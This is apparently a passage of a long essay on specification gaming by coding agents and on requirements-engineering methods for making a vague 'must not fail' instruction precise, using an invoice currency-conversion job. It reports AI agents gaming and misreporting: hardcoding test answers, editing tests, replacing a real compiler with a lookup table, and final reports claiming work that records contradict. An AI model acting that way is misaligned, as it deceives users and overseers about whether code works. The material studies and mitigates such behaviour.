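The remaining kind is a special case written to pass a test. Suppose a test gives the invoice job 500,000 yen and expects €3,000. A program could return 3,000 whenever the input is that exact amount, without converting anything. It would pass the test and get almost every other yen invoice wrong. A brittle path usually means the author forgot about other machines, but this special case serves only to pass the test, so it is the closest of the three to specification gaming.

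### Older cases of specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

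The Lego case has four parts: a literal objective (the height of the face), behaviour that meets it, a purpose behind the objective that the behaviour defeats, and a process of training or search that favoured the behaviour because it scored well. The comparison with specification gaming is weaker if any of these is missing.

A well-known example from computer games fits less well. Tom Murphy's program playfun plays old Nintendo games. It uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, then searches for button presses that raise them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, perhaps because each piece that landed earned a few points straight away. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

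Playfun's objective was to make a set of numbers rise, and pausing presumably kept the end of the game from lowering them. It was never instructed to avoid losing. The closest match among invoice programs would be one that waits forever for the rate service. It would not crash or write a wrong amount, but it would also never finish.

Automatic program repair is a better parallel because its output is code. A repair system generates many changes to a faulty program and keeps those that pass a set of tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) retell an early case from the computer scientist Westley Weimer. The repair system GenProg had to produce a program that sorted a list. The checker tested only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed with a program that returned an empty list.

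In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not pass the tests, but errors in the software that checked them had hidden this. The overwhelming majority were incorrect, and most of those only deleted functionality. For example, a patch of this kind could stop a program from crashing when it saves a file by removing the save feature.

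Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* reports that Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems, and at least as many that passed the tests. None of these systems represented what its users wanted, so a system can game its tests without intending to cheat.

Calling a solution specification gaming requires a judgement about what people wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo at the other. They know of no objective way to tell the two types apart.

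### Tests that contradict the specification

A correct program and a gamed one can be hard to tell apart, since both pass the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* with tasks that no correct program can pass. They had a model alter the tests of two existing benchmarks to conflict with the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value changes, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, the altered test is added beside the original, so the function has to return both values for the same input. Any program that passes must have violated the description, so the pass rate measures gaming directly.

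The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, which involve real software projects. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems.

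These rates cover more than hardcoding. Models sometimes edited the tests, and sometimes left them unchanged but made the program recognise them or interfered with how the tests compared results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases.

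Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. The loosest asked for a function that followed the description and passed all the tests. The next left out the request to pass the tests. With either prompt, GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, gamed more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt told the model to examine the tests, to stop and explain if any were wrong, and not to shape the code around them. Under this prompt, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% and o3's fell to 33%.

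The loosest prompt contradicts itself, because no function can follow the description and pass every test. The model must either break one of the instructions or report the conflict, so it is debatable whether a pass goes against the user's wishes. But the pass rate was still above 85% when the prompt asked the model only to follow the description. The feedback on failed submissions may have been enough to make the model treat passing the tests as its objective.

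Prompt wording mattered much less in the larger projects. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's gaming rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the agents end a task by submitting a set phrase that asked for human help had a bigger effect. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

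Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the gamed runs, the gaming consisted of correcting a wrong test. This broke an explicit instruction, but a developer might well have welcomed the change if the agent had mentioned it.

### Defective tests and a way to report them

Real test suites also contain accidental mistakes. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, along with most of the tests and the script that runs them. Nine problems are "ambiguous", meaning the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. The table shows on how many problems each agent hardcoded test answers or submitted what the researchers call a heuristic solution.

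| Agent and model | Hardcoded, 145 other problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | Heuristic, 145 other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) | 30 (20.7%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 (22.2%) | 0 |

The agents rarely hardcoded answers when the tests were sound. The much higher rates on ambiguous problems come from only nine cases, and the researchers added two of those after finding them while reviewing runs, which may have inflated the rates. It is still plausible that agents hardcode more often on ambiguous problems, because the expected answer to some of them is an arbitrary choice among several valid ones, so an ordinary correct program has almost no chance of passing.

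GPT-5's rate is 44% here, compared with about zero on ImpossibleBench's contest problems in a comparable setup. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hardcode a valid answer that differs from their own than a wrong one. If so, some of this hardcoding is closer to matching a required format than to cheating.

A heuristic solution works for many inputs without solving the general problem. For example, it might compute correct answers for small inputs and return 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these solutions as misaligned behaviour but not as clear gaming, since they may be an honest best effort. The invoice program with the fixed rate has the same structure, because it converts correctly when it has a rate and uses a constant when it doesn't.

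They also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same setup. Specification gaming declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but there was no significant trend across all the models.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested two remedies on the nine ambiguous problems. One was a tool that let the agent report a defect to an independent authority, and the other was a written policy against hardcoding outputs and editing tests. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, for 360 runs per condition. The last two columns are calculated from Gomez's reported percentages.

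| Condition | Runs with gaming | Hardcoded answers | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50 | 35 |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 32 | 22 |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 12 | 23 |
| Both | 5.3% | 4 | 15 |

With both remedies, six of the eight models stopped gaming, and all 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved hardly changed (50.6% with neither remedy, 52.5% with both), so the agents don't seem to have used the tool as an excuse to give up. Adding a single sentence against gaming to the prompt lowered the gaming rate to 16.9%, a smaller reduction than the policy produced.

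The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having somewhere to report a defect, because the prompt also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez left out six models that gamed the tests too rarely in an initial screening, so the 23.6% rate applies to models that are prone to gaming, on problems that encourage it.

Gomez also found that the agents often noticed a defect in the tests but did not report it. Across all 1,800 runs, including those with the single-sentence prompt, the agent raised a concern about the tests in its visible reasoning or code comments in 797 (44.3%), and in 684 of those it named the actual defect. The agent mentioned a concern in its submitted solution in only 213 runs (11.8%).

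### Passing the visible tests and little else

Gaming is harder to identify in large programs, because a program can fail new tests for many innocent reasons. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks that ranged from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The researchers measure gaming by the gap

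Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, for a gap of 65 percentage points.

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. The gaps grew with task size. Their 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Task size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

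Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, but most of it seems to be ordinary failure. In the database program, the agent wrote separate code for each type of query, and these pieces couldn't share information. The researchers say this wasn't deliberate, and when they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on a compiler task.

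One exploit on that compiler task meets all four conditions for gaming. The agent stored the expected output of each visible test program in a 2,900-line table and looked the answers up instead of compiling the programs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the table.

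In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, guided by an established test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs without an error message, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The established suite checked only valid programs, so rejecting invalid ones did not improve the compiler's results. The compiler failed silently on invalid input even though it had passed every test its developers used.

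In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap when they asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each task, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers then tested the agent it built on six new cases. Of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 11 ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

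Wang and colleagues traced one of the 11 to hardcoding of the two examples. Many of the other products failed on new inputs. Removing the examples would not have helped, because visible tests can be an agent's best information about what the user wants even when they mislead it. In a smaller experiment, PDF translators built without examples scored zero, while those built with two averaged 34.3.

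The coding agents didn't always disclose these problems in their final reports. In 9 of 61 reports, the agent claimed to have completed something, but its own records contradicted the claim. None of these 9 reports included an admission of partial failure.

### Is the fixed exchange rate a case of gaming?

None of these five studies gave an agent a robustness instruction, so their relevance to the rate of 1.0 depends on how well the comparison with specification gaming holds.

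The comparison is weakest in how the objective is set. The robot arm was given a literal objective, the height of a Lego block's face. But "this must not fail" is not a literal objective until someone chooses a meaning for it, so a model that takes it to mean "this must not crash" has partly chosen its own objective.

Once "fail" is defined, it is easy to check whether the code fails. The program with the fixed rate never stops at a timeout and never leaves an invoice without an amount, so it does not fail under two of the three readings set out earlier. Under the third, which counts any wrong amount as a failure, it fails nearly every time the rate service times out.

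A company converts invoices to charge the right amounts, and the program defeats that purpose when it bills €500,000 instead of €3,000. Some of the experiments are less clear on this point. In 70 of the 193 runs that Gomez counted as gaming, the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution, so the user still got a working program.

It is much less certain that any process favoured the fixed rate because it scored well. Nothing in the conversation scores the code against the instruction "this must not fail." Training may have rewarded such fallbacks earlier, but that explanation is still untested. The fixed rate therefore has the same outcome as specification gaming, but there is no clear evidence that it has the same cause.

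A test suite would add the scorer that this case lacks. Suppose a developer adds a test that switches off the rate service, runs the job, and checks that it finishes with a euro amount on every invoice. A program can pass only by making up a rate or using an old one. The test would therefore turn the finance manager's vague sentence into a precise objective that rules out the best program, the one that sets invoices aside. An agent that edits its code until the test passes will end up with a fallback rate, and 1.0 is the easiest to write.

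When a coding agent writes both the code and the tests, it decides what counts as a failure, so passing those tests adds little evidence that the user will be satisfied.

### Gaming, misunderstanding or a reasonable guess

A model can write the same line of code for different reasons. It may have misunderstood what the invoices are for. It may have understood and made a reasonable guess about a case the user left open. Or it may have produced code that looks finished despite evidence that the user would object. Three questions help distinguish these explanations.

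| Explanation | Can the model state the user's purpose? | Does it disclose the choice? | Does clarification change the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | No, or it states the wrong one | Sometimes | Yes |
| Reasonable guess | Yes, and it can name what is unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Gaming | Yes | No | Not reliably |

A developer can check whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge by asking it, in a new conversation, what should happen to an invoice when no exchange rate is available. If it answers that the job should never invent a rate, lack of knowledge can't explain the rate of 1.0. But the question draws attention to the problem, and the model may not have considered it while writing the code. Reasoning that the model produced before the code is better evidence. Gomez's results suggest that this evidence often exists, at least for defective tests.

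Disclosure is easier to observe. If the summary included the line "if the rate service times out, the job uses a rate of 1.0", the finance manager could object within seconds. The choice would still be bad, but it would no longer be silently added behaviour. An omission is harder to interpret, because a summary can't list every line of a program and the model may have thought the rate too small a detail to mention. An omission is stronger evidence when the model has already described the choice as a problem in its reasoning, as happened with the defective tests in many of Gomez's runs.

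When a clearer prompt stops a model from gaming tests, that is weak evidence that the model had misunderstood the task. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% to 1% under the strictest prompt, but that prompt also forbade the model to shape its code around flawed tests. A model that games whenever nobody forbids it would have improved just as much. The cases where clarification fails are more informative. With the same strict prompt, o3 still gamed 33% of the tasks, and GPT-5 gamed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks despite equally plain instructions. Confusion about what the user wanted is a poor explanation for those runs, unless the agents lost track of the instructions in a long session.

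For the invoice job, the clarification could be one sentence, such as "a wrong amount is worse than a missing one". If the model's next version sets the affected invoices aside, all three explanations for the first version remain possible, though gaming would be hard to show without evidence of it in the model's reasoning. If the next version replaces 1.0 with a fixed rate of 0.90 for dollars and the summary doesn't mention it, a misunderstanding becomes much less likely. Even then, the developer should first check that the job had a way to set invoices aside, because an agent that couldn't report a failure may have had little choice but to produce a number.

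## How requirements engineering makes a quality requirement precise

The sentence "a wrong amount is worse than a missing one" settles one question about the invoice job but leaves open how many invoices may be missing, when the rest have to be ready, and who should be told which ones are missing. Requirements engineers worked on this problem long before language models wrote code, and have several methods for finding the decisions a vague requirement leaves out.

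### Why engineers distrust the label "non-functional"

*On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) compares 11 definitions of "non-functional requirement" and finds no consensus on what the term covers. One problem is that a requirement's label depends on how it is worded. A requirement that the system prevent unauthorised access to customer data is non-functional under all the definitions. If its author instead writes that the database shall admit only users with a valid name and password, it becomes functional, although the concern is still security.

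Glinz also criticises a glossary that lists failure and recovery as non-functional matters, because he says what a system does when something fails is "clearly" a functional issue. He prefers to classify a requirement by why someone stated it. If they wanted to specify the system's behaviour or its reaction to some input, the requirement is functional, whatever its wording. By this rule, "must not fail" is a functional requirement if the finance manager is worried about what the job does after a timeout.

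The wording of a requirement still affects how it can be tested. A tester can test stated behaviour or measure a number, but according to Glinz, nobody can directly verify a requirement that names only a quality. Either the client has to judge the finished system, or someone has to derive a more concrete requirement from the original one.

*Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016) reports the analysis of 11 industrial specifications mentioned at the start. The specifications came from five companies and covered systems in areas such as finance, railways and traffic management. The companies had labelled 346 of their 1,841 requirements as non-functional or as a particular quality. Splitting those that combined several demands gave 530 requirements to classify. Of these, 396 (74.7%) described behaviour. The rest described how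 the system was built or presented, such as the operating system it had to run on. About half of the 530 described behaviour visible from outside the system, which testers could have checked with ordinary system tests.

Some of the examples concern failure. One required the system to be able to restore a running configuration after a crash. Another required critical components to restart after a failure "when feasible", which describes behaviour but leaves the engineer to decide when a restart is feasible.

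The exact share depends on judgement. In a preliminary round, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers drew up a decision tree and did the final classification as a pair. They also left out 56 of the original requirements, some because they were too vague or incomplete to understand. The 74.7% therefore covers only requirements that were clear enough to classify, and "must not fail" might well have been left out.

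The label affects how companies treat a requirement. In *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (2016), the same three researchers surveyed 103 practitioners. One respondent wrote that functional requirements get detailed plans, while work on quality requirements is often unplanned. Another could easily derive test cases from functional requirements but knew no method for deriving them from quality requirements.

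Reliability may get the least attention of all. Haindl and Plösch (2022), in *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements*, interviewed 11 experts from companies in Austria about how precisely they specified security, maintainability, performance, portability and reliability. The companies mostly didn't specify reliability because, the experts explained, they relied on middleware, the ready-made software that connects a program to networks and databases. Middleware can repeat a failed call to the exchange-rate service, but it can't determine whether yesterday's rate is good enough for a bill.

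In 72% of the companies, people gathered quality requirements in informal meetings without a method or checklist. One reason the experts gave was that "the engineers know what it should work like". A user who types "must not fail" into a prompt similarly assumes that the model knows how the code should work.

*Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (Robiolo, 2019) summarises an earlier study of ten practitioners at five companies, which suggested that projects tend to dismiss undocumented quality requirements. Teams may also leave requirements undocumented because they don't intend to deliver them.

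### What a client can check

Once an engineer has picked a meaning for a vague requirement, such as "quickly" in Chopra's example, the client still has to find out whether the system meets it. Chopra calls a requirement satisfiable if an observer can tell that the system has met it in a particular case, and falsifiable if an observer can tell that the system has violated it.

"Goods shall be ordered within two days" is both satisfiable and falsifiable. "Goods shall eventually be ordered" is satisfiable, because placing the order meets it, but it is not falsifiable, because an order that hasn't been placed yet may still be placed later. Chopra considers this worse than an impossible requirement. An engineer who can't meet a requirement will probably discuss it with the client. But if the requirement is unfalsifiable, the engineer can give it any meaning, or even build nothing, and the client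 can never show a violation.

If the finance manager writes that the invoice job "shall eventually convert every invoice", an invoice still unconverted after a year on a list doesn't violate the requirement. "Must not fail" at least rules out a crash, but the manager and the developer could still disagree about whether anything milder counts as a failure.

A requirement can include a number and still be imprecise. Chopra discusses a requirement to order goods within two days "in 60% of the instances", which is similar to an example in an IEEE standard. Nobody can tell whether a system violates it, because it doesn't specify which instances count. Changing it to "60% of the instances each month" fixes this.

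In Chopra's formal version, a requirement divides the possible states of the world into legal and illegal ones, and it is falsifiable only if some states are illegal. A falsifiable requirement for the invoice job would be that at 06:00, for every invoice x,

converted(x) or listed(x),

where "listed" means that x is on the list of invoices set aside for a person to deal with. An invoice that is neither converted nor listed is a violation, and anyone with access to the database can look for one.

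A requirement can be falsifiable and still be wrong. "Every invoice shall have a euro amount by 06:00" is falsifiable, but the program that converts yen to euros at a rate of 1.0 meets it every night. The manager therefore also has to work out which violations matter.

### From a vague goal to a measurable one

In *The NFR Framework in Action*, Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos treat a quality as a softgoal, an aim with no sharp line between success and failure. They use the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice" for a design that meets a softgoal well enough rather than completely.

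The developer draws the softgoals as a diagram and splits each into narrower ones. In the chapter's example, a credit card system has to keep its accounts secure, so the developer splits security into confidentiality, availability and integrity, and then splits integrity into completeness and accuracy. The developer then marks the most important softgoals with an exclamation mark, lists possible designs, and records which softgoals each design helps or hurts.

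The invoice job needs to treat completeness and accuracy separately because they conflict when no rate is available. Using yesterday's rate helps completeness and hurts accuracy, while setting invoices aside does the opposite. Repeating the call helps completeness without hurting accuracy, but it makes the run longer, which affects a third softgoal, finishing by morning. If the manager puts the exclamation mark on accuracy, the job can't use yesterday's rate.

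The diagram doesn't show how much completeness the company will give up, and it can become unwieldy. Chung and colleagues say they make no claim about how easy large diagrams are to handle.

A fit criterion is a measurable test that decides whether a requirement has been met. In *Mastering the Requirements Process*, Robertson and Robertson (2012) give the example of a rope "of a suitable size". Nobody can test whether a rope fits that description until someone states a length. In their earlier *Volere Requirements Specification Template* (2003), they argue that a requirement is ambiguous or not understood well enough if nobody can write a fit criterion for it.

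The template includes a procedure for making a goal measurable. The person writing the goal defines every adjective and adverb, replaces pronouns with names, and makes sure each noun has one meaning. For example, a company wants to give "immediate and complete response" to customers who order by telephone. "Immediate" becomes "during the course of a telephone call", and "complete" becomes the product's availability and price.

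The pronoun in "This must not fail" needs replacing because it could refer to the nightly job alone or also to sending the invoices to customers. If it means the job alone, and accuracy matters most, a fit criterion could require every euro amount to equal the original amount multiplied by a rate the service returned that night. A tester can check this for each invoice. But a job that converts nothing would also pass, so completeness needs its own criterion.

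The manager may not have a number for that. Robertson and Robertson have clients rate each requirement twice from 1 to 5, once for how pleased they would be if the product met it and once for how displeased they would be if it didn't. A manager who rates their displeasure at 5 for a wrong amount and 2 for a missing one has made preventing wrong amounts the priority without choosing any thresholds.

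*A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* (Glinz, 2008) describes a format for quantifying a quality requirement, which draws on the work of the engineer Tom Gilb. The format has a scale, a measurement procedure, a planned value and a lowest acceptable value. In one example, a service with volunteer drivers wants its dispatchers to spend less time on each request than they do today. The planned reduction is 50% and the lowest acceptable reduction is 30%, averaged over 20 requests.

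For the invoice job, the scale could be the percentage of a month's invoices that have a correct euro amount by 06:00 the next morning. The planned value might be 99.9% and the lowest acceptable value 99%. On ordinary nights, a job that tries each invoice up to three times easily meets both. But one all-night outage in a month of 30 nights lowers the percentage to 96.7%, and no code that uses only the current exchange rate can prevent that.

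Measuring over a year only makes the problem rarer. A limit of 99% then allows three outage nights but not four. If the service is down for one night in 200, as assumed earlier, and the outages are independent, about one year in nine will have four or more outage nights. Choosing a scale therefore shows that the manager hasn't decided whether nights without a rate service count against the job.

### Naming the events

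In their textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman answer that kind of question with a quality scenario. It has six parts: the source of an event, the event itself (the stimulus), the part of the system it affects (the artefact), the conditions at the time (the environment), the response, and a measure of the response. Because the environment is a separate part, an isolated timeout and an outage become separate scenarios.

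| Part | Isolated timeout | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Exchange-rate service | Exchange-rate service |
| Stimulus | No answer within 30 seconds | No answer within 30 seconds, again and again |
| Artefact | Nightly invoice job | Nightly invoice job |
| Environment | Service answers at least 95% of first requests | Service answers fewer than 95% |
| Response | Try up to three times, then set the invoice aside | The same, until a deadline, then set aside the rest |
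| Measure | At most one invoice in 1,000 set aside over a month | List of unconverted invoices ready by 05:30 |

The limit in the first scenario can be met even under the worst conditions its environment allows. If 5% of calls time out independently, all three attempts fail for one invoice in 8,000.

The measure in the second scenario shows that a deadline was missing. Without one, an outage leads to the 25-hour run described earlier. If the job starts at midnight and has to stop at 05:30, it tries 220 invoices at 90 seconds each and sets the other 780 aside untried. The deadline also works well in a shorter outage. If the service recovers at 03:00, the job has set aside 120 invoices and can still convert the other 880.

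Scenarios cover only the events that somebody thinks of. In 2000, Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier described obstacle analysis, a way to search for others. The analyst supposes that a goal has not been met and works backwards to the conditions, called obstacles, that could explain the failure. The analyst estimates how likely and how harmful each obstacle is, then decides whether to prevent it, make it less likely, weaken the goal, limit the damage or leave the obstacle alone.

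Suppose the goal is that a person hears about every unconverted invoice before the working day begins. This could fail because the accountant who receives the list of unconverted invoices is on holiday, so the list has to go to whoever is on duty. It could also fail because the server was off and the job never started. Nobody would then get a list or an alert, just as on a morning when every invoice was converted. An exception handler inside the job can't help, because none of the job's code runs. One remedy is to send the list every night, even when it is empty, and have a separate monitoring program raise an alarm if no list arrives.

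One obstacle to the goal of accurate amounts is that the service may respond in time but return a wrong rate. The job could compare each rate with the previous day's and set aside invoices where the difference is suspiciously large. Or the company could decide that the service is dependable enough and accept the risk.

People can think of obstacles indefinitely, so obstacle analysis has the same weakness as the "what if" question that led an agent to add an unrequested method to Astropy. An honest estimate of each obstacle's likelihood and harm gives the analyst a reason to stop.

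The last step is to write the answers down so that a reader can spot gaps. In 2009, Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published a small set of sentence patterns for this, called the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS). A requirement for an ordinary event starts with "when", while one for an unwanted event takes the form "If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]."

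The pattern has the same structure as an exception handler. Its trigger corresponds to the `except` line and its response to the lines under it, so a reviewer can compare the specification with the code almost line by line. A missing response is also easier to notice than in "must not fail", because an "if" without a "then" is visibly unfinished.

### The invoice requirement, rewritten

The table below puts the answers together. The right-hand column shows which method exposed the decision.

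| Requirement | Exposed by |
|---|---|
| The job shall calculate euro amounts only from rates that the service returned during the same run. | Softgoals, fit criterion |
| If the service has not answered after 30 seconds, then the job shall repeat the request, making at most three attempts. | Quality scenario |
| If the third attempt fails, then the job shall leave the invoice without a euro amount and put it on the list. | Softgoals |
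| If any invoices remain at 05:30, then the job shall put them on the list and stop. | Quality scenario |
| When the job ends, it shall send the list to the accountant on duty, even if the list is empty. | Obstacle analysis |
| If no list has arrived by 06:00, then the monitoring program shall phone the engineer on duty. | Obstacle analysis |
| Accepted: one invoice in 1,000 on the list over a month, and any number on nights when the service answers fewer than 95% of first requests. | Gilb's scale, quality scenario |
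| Accepted: wrong amounts that result from wrong rates supplied by the service. | Obstacle analysis |

Two of the programs compared at the start substitute a rate, which breaks the first requirement. The program that makes three attempts and then sets the invoice aside comes closest to meeting the requirements, but it would need a deadline and would need to send its list even when nothing has gone wrong.

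The specification also changes what a test should check. A developer can switch off the rate service, run the job and confirm that it stores no euro amounts and lists all 1,000 invoices. Unlike the earlier test that required an amount on every invoice, this one gives an agent no reason to make up a rate.

### Invented numbers, cost and prototypes

Somebody had to choose the numbers in the table, however authoritative they look. The nature of invoicing doesn't make 95% the right boundary for an outage, or one in 1,000 the right limit. If a developer asks a model to make "must not fail" precise, it can produce similar figures in seconds, and they may have no more basis in the company's needs than a rate of 1.0. The model's figures are still an improvement in one respect, because the manager can read them and object.

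A precise figure can also be wrong. Haindl and Plösch illustrate their method with an online bookshop that has to be "resilient to external outages". For the task of searching for a book, they turn this into a mean time between failures of less than one minute. Taken literally, that requires the search to fail more than once a minute on average. They presumably meant recovery time. The error is only in an illustration, but an agent given it as a requirement would have a measurable target that is the opposite of resilience.

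Labeling the guesses is more honest. Wagner, Deissenboeck and Winter (2008), in *Managing Quality Requirements Using Activity-Based Quality Models*, tried their method on a published specification for a car's instrument panel. The method requires ranking what matters most to the people involved. The researchers put safe driving first, but they say they don't know how the manufacturer would have ranked it.

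Writing everything down also takes time. Glinz calculates that a team following one international standard to quantify "user friendly" must agree on target values for 28 measures. Five of the 11 experts Haindl and Plösch interviewed expected the proposed method to create extra work, though they thought the benefits would outweigh it.

Glinz therefore rejects the rule that every quality requirement needs a number. He points out that people have built many successful products without such numbers. A car buyer doesn't specify a working engine in the contract, because buyer and dealer both take it for granted. Glinz defines the value of a precise requirement as the reduction in the risk of building the wrong system, minus the cost of writing the requirement. The reduction matters most when the client is important and a failure is likely and would be expensive.

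Suppose writing the invoice specification takes 300 euros' worth of the manager's and a developer's time. If each wrong invoice costs 200 euros to correct, a job that falls back to a rate of 1.0 causes about 4,000 euros of corrections on an ordinary night. The specification pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one such night by 7.5 percentage points. A similar specification for the travel website that shows rough prices would probably cost more than the errors it prevents, and a sentence such as "yesterday's rate is fine" would be enough.

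The car example applies less well to a language model. Glinz accepts a vague requirement when the supplier has worked with the client for years and knows the business. A model starting a new conversation usually has no such history unless the user or the project's files provide it.

Vagueness also causes problems, and one that Glinz identifies is that developers deliver more than anyone needs. His example is a client who asks for "a highly available system" and pays for one that runs around the clock, but would be happy with one that runs from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. on working days. A needless null check is overbuilding on a smaller scale, and it comes from the same kind of instruction.

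Measuring only part of a quality to save time can be worse than measuring nothing. Glinz warns that a team that concentrates on a few selected measures may neglect the others completely. If the invoice specification contained only the limit of one missing invoice in 1,000, code could meet it by making up rates, so the specification also needs the requirement that forbids made-up rates.

Another objection is that people often can't state what they want until they have seen something that works. Wagner and colleagues list prototypes among the main ways to discover quality requirements. The finance manager might learn in the first week that the service has no rate for one customer's currency, so the same invoices land on the list every night. The methods above might not have revealed this. The objection is stronger now that a coding agent can produce a working version in minutes.

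But a trial run shows only what happens during it. If the rate service has an all-night outage once in 200 nights, a two-week trial has a 93% chance of missing it. The manager would see the job cope with ordinary timeouts but learn nothing about the case in which the programs differ most. A prototype helps with rare failures only if the developer causes some of them on purpose, and choosing which ones requires a list of scenarios or obstacles.

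### Do the methods improve the result?

Most of the evidence is practitioners' opinions. *An Industry-Driven Template for the Documentation of Non-Functional Requirements*, by Molenaar and Dalpiaz, presents a form with fields for a requirement's source, priority, fit criteria and tests. In its worked example, a system has to be available for 99.8% of office hours, which the fit criterion expresses as at most 4.8 minutes of downtime per working week.

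In autumn 2025, seven practitioners each used the form to write one fictitious requirement. Six said the fit criteria helped make the requirement more specific and measurable, and all seven said they would use the form again. But some had helped shape the form in an earlier discussion group, and they were less sure that it would help with testing. Molenaar and Dalpiaz didn't examine whether the form leads to better requirements.

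Kopczyńska and colleagues (2018) found that people who used templates wrote more complete quality requirements than people who worked without them. More complete requirements don't guarantee a program that fails less often or makes its failures more visible. The study's catalogue held 400 templates, but about a fifth of them accounted for almost 80% of the requirements in 40 projects, so a short list may provide most of the benefit.

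In the survey of 103 practitioners, Eckhardt and colleagues found that many of the reasons people gave for or against documenting quality requirements separately were based on expectations rather than evidence. This is a reason to be cautious about opinions in this field.

Molenaar and Dalpiaz suggest that language models could help people fill in the form or draft requirements from a system's existing documents, but they leave this to future work. The ArchCode experiment came close to testing this, except that the model supplied the requirements itself. A model could also write every line of the table above for the invoice job, but only the company can say whether an accountant is on duty at 06:00 or whether a late invoice costs less than a wrong one.

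## When a model should ask, assume or report its choice

A model told "this must not fail" can ask the finance manager what that means, choose a meaning and state it, or choose one silently. The experiments on unclear coding requests made details vague or removed them, then measured how well models coped. Most of these details were about what a program should compute, and none were robustness instructions.

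### Unclear descriptions and code that runs

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 1,304 small programming tasks from HumanEval and a harder benchmark, BigCodeBench. A model rewrote each task description in four ways. Three of the rewrites made a word, a phrase or the grammar ambiguous, and the fourth left out a detail. The researchers call the fourth kind vague, but by the definitions used earlier it is incomplete. People checked the rewrites for 328 of the tasks. Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 then wrote five programs for each description, and the researchers ran the programs against the original tests.

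In one rewrite, the program has to remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it could keep one copy of each number, or drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 5. Both readings are reasonable, but only one passes the tests.

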